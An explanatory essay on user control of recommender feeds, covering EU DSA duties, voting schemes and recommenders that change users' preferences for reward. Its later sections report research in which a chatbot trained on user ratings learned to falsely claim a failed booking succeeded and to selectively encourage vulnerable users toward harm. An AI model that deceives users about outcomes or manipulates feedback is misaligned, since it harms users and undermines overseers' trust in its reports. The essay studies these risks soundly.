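Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must also describe any options users have to change or influence those parameters. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this applies to all online platforms, not only the largest. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear.

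Article 38 also requires very large platforms, which the law firm Freshfields describes as those with over 45 million monthly users, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts is a common example of a version without profiling.

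The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, interpreted these duties in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (September 2026). It said platforms should present the options equally and shouldn't nudge people towards the profiled one. While the non-profiled option is active, platforms should also stop collecting and processing data to profile the user.

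Freshfields summarises Article 27 as a duty to let users modify the parameters, but the phrase "any options" seems to require platforms only to describe the options that exist. Neither article requires a platform to accept requests in words, or sets a minimum weight or duration for them. A platform could probably accept a request for "less outrage", give it almost no weight and still comply, provided it described its system accurately.

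Article 38 lets users opt out of profiling, but it doesn't give them control over a personalised feed. A chronological feed does little for someone who wants recommendations with less outrage if the accounts they follow post angry content. It is also unclear how the rules apply to a stored profile of preferences. The user wrote those preferences deliberately, but a system that combines them with viewing history to infer interests is probably profiling. Turning profiling off might therefore also disable the preferences the user wrote.

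Regulators have also begun to challenge the design of feeds. In July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram have addictive designs, according to Stanciuc's *EU* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms among the features concerned, alongside infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. In November, the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). These cases concern the harm a feed may do, which a platform could reduce without giving users more say over what they see.

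### When a request affects other people

A sincere, well-considered request can still conflict with someone else's interests. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) lists the people a recommender affects besides its users. In music streaming, these include performers, songwriters, record labels and concert venue owners. A listener who asks for familiar songs leaves fewer openings for new artists to build an audience. The streaming company may also prefer popular songs if they earn it more money.

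A request that changes only one person's feed has little effect on others, but the effect grows when the platform uses many people's requests to train a shared model. If most users who write feedback ask for less politics, the model may downrank posts in which members of a minority describe discrimination, even in the feeds of people who want to see them. Classifiers can make this worse. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov et al., 2021) notes that models for detecting abusive language can make racially biased and gender-biased errors.

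People who never give feedback would also get a feed shaped by those who do. At the rates reported in the workshop, a few percent of users could decide what counts as "outrage" for everyone. Weighting the feedback, as TikTok does with survey answers, might only partly correct for this. Participants doubted that users who rarely tap a button would write full sentences to an assistant.

Some people give feedback to influence other people's feeds. Cunningham and colleagues describe users who report or block posts to make them less visible to others. Platforms respond by limiting how much these signals count or by giving users trust scores. Written complaints would need similar protection, particularly since a language model can produce thousands of differently worded ones. Applying each request only to the requester's own feed by default would remove much of the incentive for manipulation.

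A feed that satisfies all its users can still harm the wider public. If everyone asks for fewer posts from political opponents, each person may be happier while public debate suffers. But if the platform overrides those requests, it is deciding what is good for democracy. A modest compromise is to honour the requests by cutting opponents' insults before cutting their views, much like the tie-breaking rule that Milli and colleagues tried.

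### Voting and deliberation

Stray and colleagues argue that the people a recommender affects should help decide what it optimises. Their main example is a volunteer food-delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. An algorithm then assigned deliveries by treating the models' outputs as votes. It distributed food more fairly, and participants also considered it fairer.

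The service used a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. Suppose 100 people vote on three policies for a feed, with 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

| Policy | 60 people who avoid politics | 40 people who follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all political posts | 2 points each | 0 points each | 120 |
| Remove only posts with insults | 1 point each | 2 points each | 140 |
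| Change nothing | 0 points each | 1 point each | 40 |

The policy on insults wins, although 60% of voters would rather remove politics altogether, so in this case the count protects the minority. But the majority can defeat this compromise by pretending to like it least. If the 60 people rank it third, it drops to 80 points and the total ban wins with 120.

A food-delivery service also has a few clearly defined groups, whereas a global platform serves millions of overlapping communities. Someone has to decide who votes, how to represent people who don't, and which policies are on the ballot. If the platform makes those decisions, it keeps much of its power. Its employees may not have much say either. Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would be useful.

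Users and practitioners may also mean different things by the same word. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about recommenders on Chinese platforms for local services. Both groups cared about fairness but approached it from different starting points, and users thought practitioners were doing too little about privacy and trustworthiness. A vote on whether a feed should be "fair" would hide such differences, so participants need concrete examples to judge.

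Stray and colleagues suggest handling conflicts within one person by asking that person for a considered judgement afterwards. A platform could show someone a summary of the past month's recommendations, give them time to reflect, and ask how well the feed matched their goals. This would help with the user who requested less outrage and then watched the fights. The request should stand if they regret the viewing, but the platform can drop it if they enjoyed the viewing and no longer care about the request.

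Few people would complete such a review every month, and those who did might give the answer that makes them look best. The feed has also had time to influence users before they reflect on it. A user who has watched angry videos for a month may sincerely approve of them, partly because of that exposure.

### How a feed can change what its user wants

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) study recommenders that earn more reward by changing their users' preferences, which they call user tampering. By their definition, a trained recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences. A recommender can find a sequence of recommendations that earns this extra reward through trial and error, without any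 concept of manipulation.

They tested this in a simulation with 30 recommendations per session and a choice of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later. The recommender used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

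With left-wing users, the recommender first showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles to find out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which strengthened their preference for left-wing articles. Finally, it exploited that stronger preference. It learned to exploit tampering with every type of user except the centrist.

The result shows that an ordinary learning method will use a polarising effect if one exists, but not that real feeds polarise people, because the researchers built the effect into the simulation. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as polarisation and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Those experiments are somewhat reassuring, but they compare individual users and can't detect changes in what creators decide to make. They also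 provide little evidence about narrower preferences, such as a taste for angry videos.

### A small model of the loop

A simple example shows how this could affect a written request. Suppose a user is either calm or hooked on outrage. A calm user gives the feed 4 points of engagement for a day of local news and 1 point for a day of outrage. One day of outrage gets the user hooked, after which outrage earns 6 points a day and local news only 2. A day of local news makes the user calm again. Starting from calm, the totals over H days are

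local news every day: 4H

outrage every day: 1 + 6(H − 1) = 6H − 5

Local news scores 8 points to outrage's 7 over two days, but outrage scores 13 to local news's 12 over three. A recommender that plans three or more days ahead therefore has an incentive to get the user hooked on outrage, even though the user, when calm, dislikes it.

Suppose the user has asked for less outrage, and the system subtracts c points for each day it breaks the request. If the request stays in force, outrage earns 6H − 5 − cH. With c = 1, outrage takes six days to come out ahead. With c = 2 or more it never does, so the incentive disappears.

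But a hooked user may withdraw the request. If that happens after the first day, the penalty applies only once, and outrage scores 6H − 5 − c. Even a penalty of 5 points is too small from the sixth day onwards, when outrage leads by 26 to 24. Any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small. A heavy weight on requests therefore protects users only as long as the recommender can't raise its score by changing those requests.

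### Testing the defences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the general problem of serving someone whose preferences the system can change. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe in them. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, so designers have to decide which version's evaluation to use.

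They compare eight possible objectives. The table applies five of them to the model above, without the penalty, over three days for a user who starts calm. It assumes that without the recommender, the user would see only local news.

| What the system maximises | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's rating by the user at the time | Outrage, 13 to 12 | Rewards the system for getting the user hooked |
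| All ratings by the user at the end | Outrage, 18 to 12 | Ignores the calm user's objections entirely |
| All ratings by the user at the start | Local news, 12 to 3 | Keeps a user who starts hooked on outrage |
| The next day's rating only | Local news, 4 to 1 | Doesn't help a hooked user recover |
| Improvements that every version of the user accepts | Local news | Rules out almost any change |

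Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to the first objective. A monthly review that asks only for the user's present opinion resembles the second. Rating everything by the user's original preferences makes old requests permanent, which can harm the user even though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep him miserable. Holding a user to an old resolution to watch only serious documentaries could be the same mistake.

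In this model, a system that plans only one step ahead does not get the user hooked. But if something else hooks the user, such as a video from a friend, outrage becomes the best next step and the system keeps showing it. Planning one step ahead can also miss harms that appear later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but erodes trust over time, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring planning further ahead.

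The last objective accepts a policy only if every possible version of the user considers it at least as good as having no recommender. This guards against manipulation but also blocks influence that people might welcome, such as a gradual introduction to classical music. In the model, the calm user objects to even one day of outrage, so the recommender can only leave the feed alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

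Kasirzadeh and Evans also examined defences designed for systems that tamper with their own reward functions. Most of these require that the user's hidden preferences have no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet that condition, because it learns from clicks, which depend on those preferences. One remaining option is to reward the system using a separate model of the user's preferences instead of their clicks. But that model would have to reflect real changes of interest and not changes the feed had caused, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the two.

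### When the recommender can talk

Recommenders that ask follow-up questions or discuss a request can influence feedback more directly than a video feed can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this risk with chatbots by repeatedly training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

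In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When only 2% of users would reward encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

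These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short planning horizon didn't prevent manipulation. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but no version of this filter was clearly best, including one that gave the judge a written constitution. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

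A recommender rewarded for receiving few complaints could learn something similar. When a user requests less outrage, it might ask, "Are you sure you want to miss what everyone is talking about?" If the user gives in, the system records no complaint and no conflict between words and behaviour. A platform can reduce this risk by asking about preferences in fixed, neutral wording and by excluding the answers from the reward for the model that asks the questions.

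The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. The results don't show how often real people would do so, but they show why averages can miss the problem. If the share of people who regret their viewing rises from 5% to 10% among 2% of users, the overall share rises only from 5% to 5.1%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also barely detected the chatbot's new behaviour, and Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged replies from the training conversations.

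A platform could run a randomised test to see whether its recommendations influence what users ask for. Among people who ask for "less outrage", it could give the request a high weight for some and a low weight for others, then compare how many withdraw it over the following months. More withdrawals in the low-weight group might mean that the extra outrage had changed what those users wanted, or that they had given up on a request that didn't work. The platform would have to ask them why.
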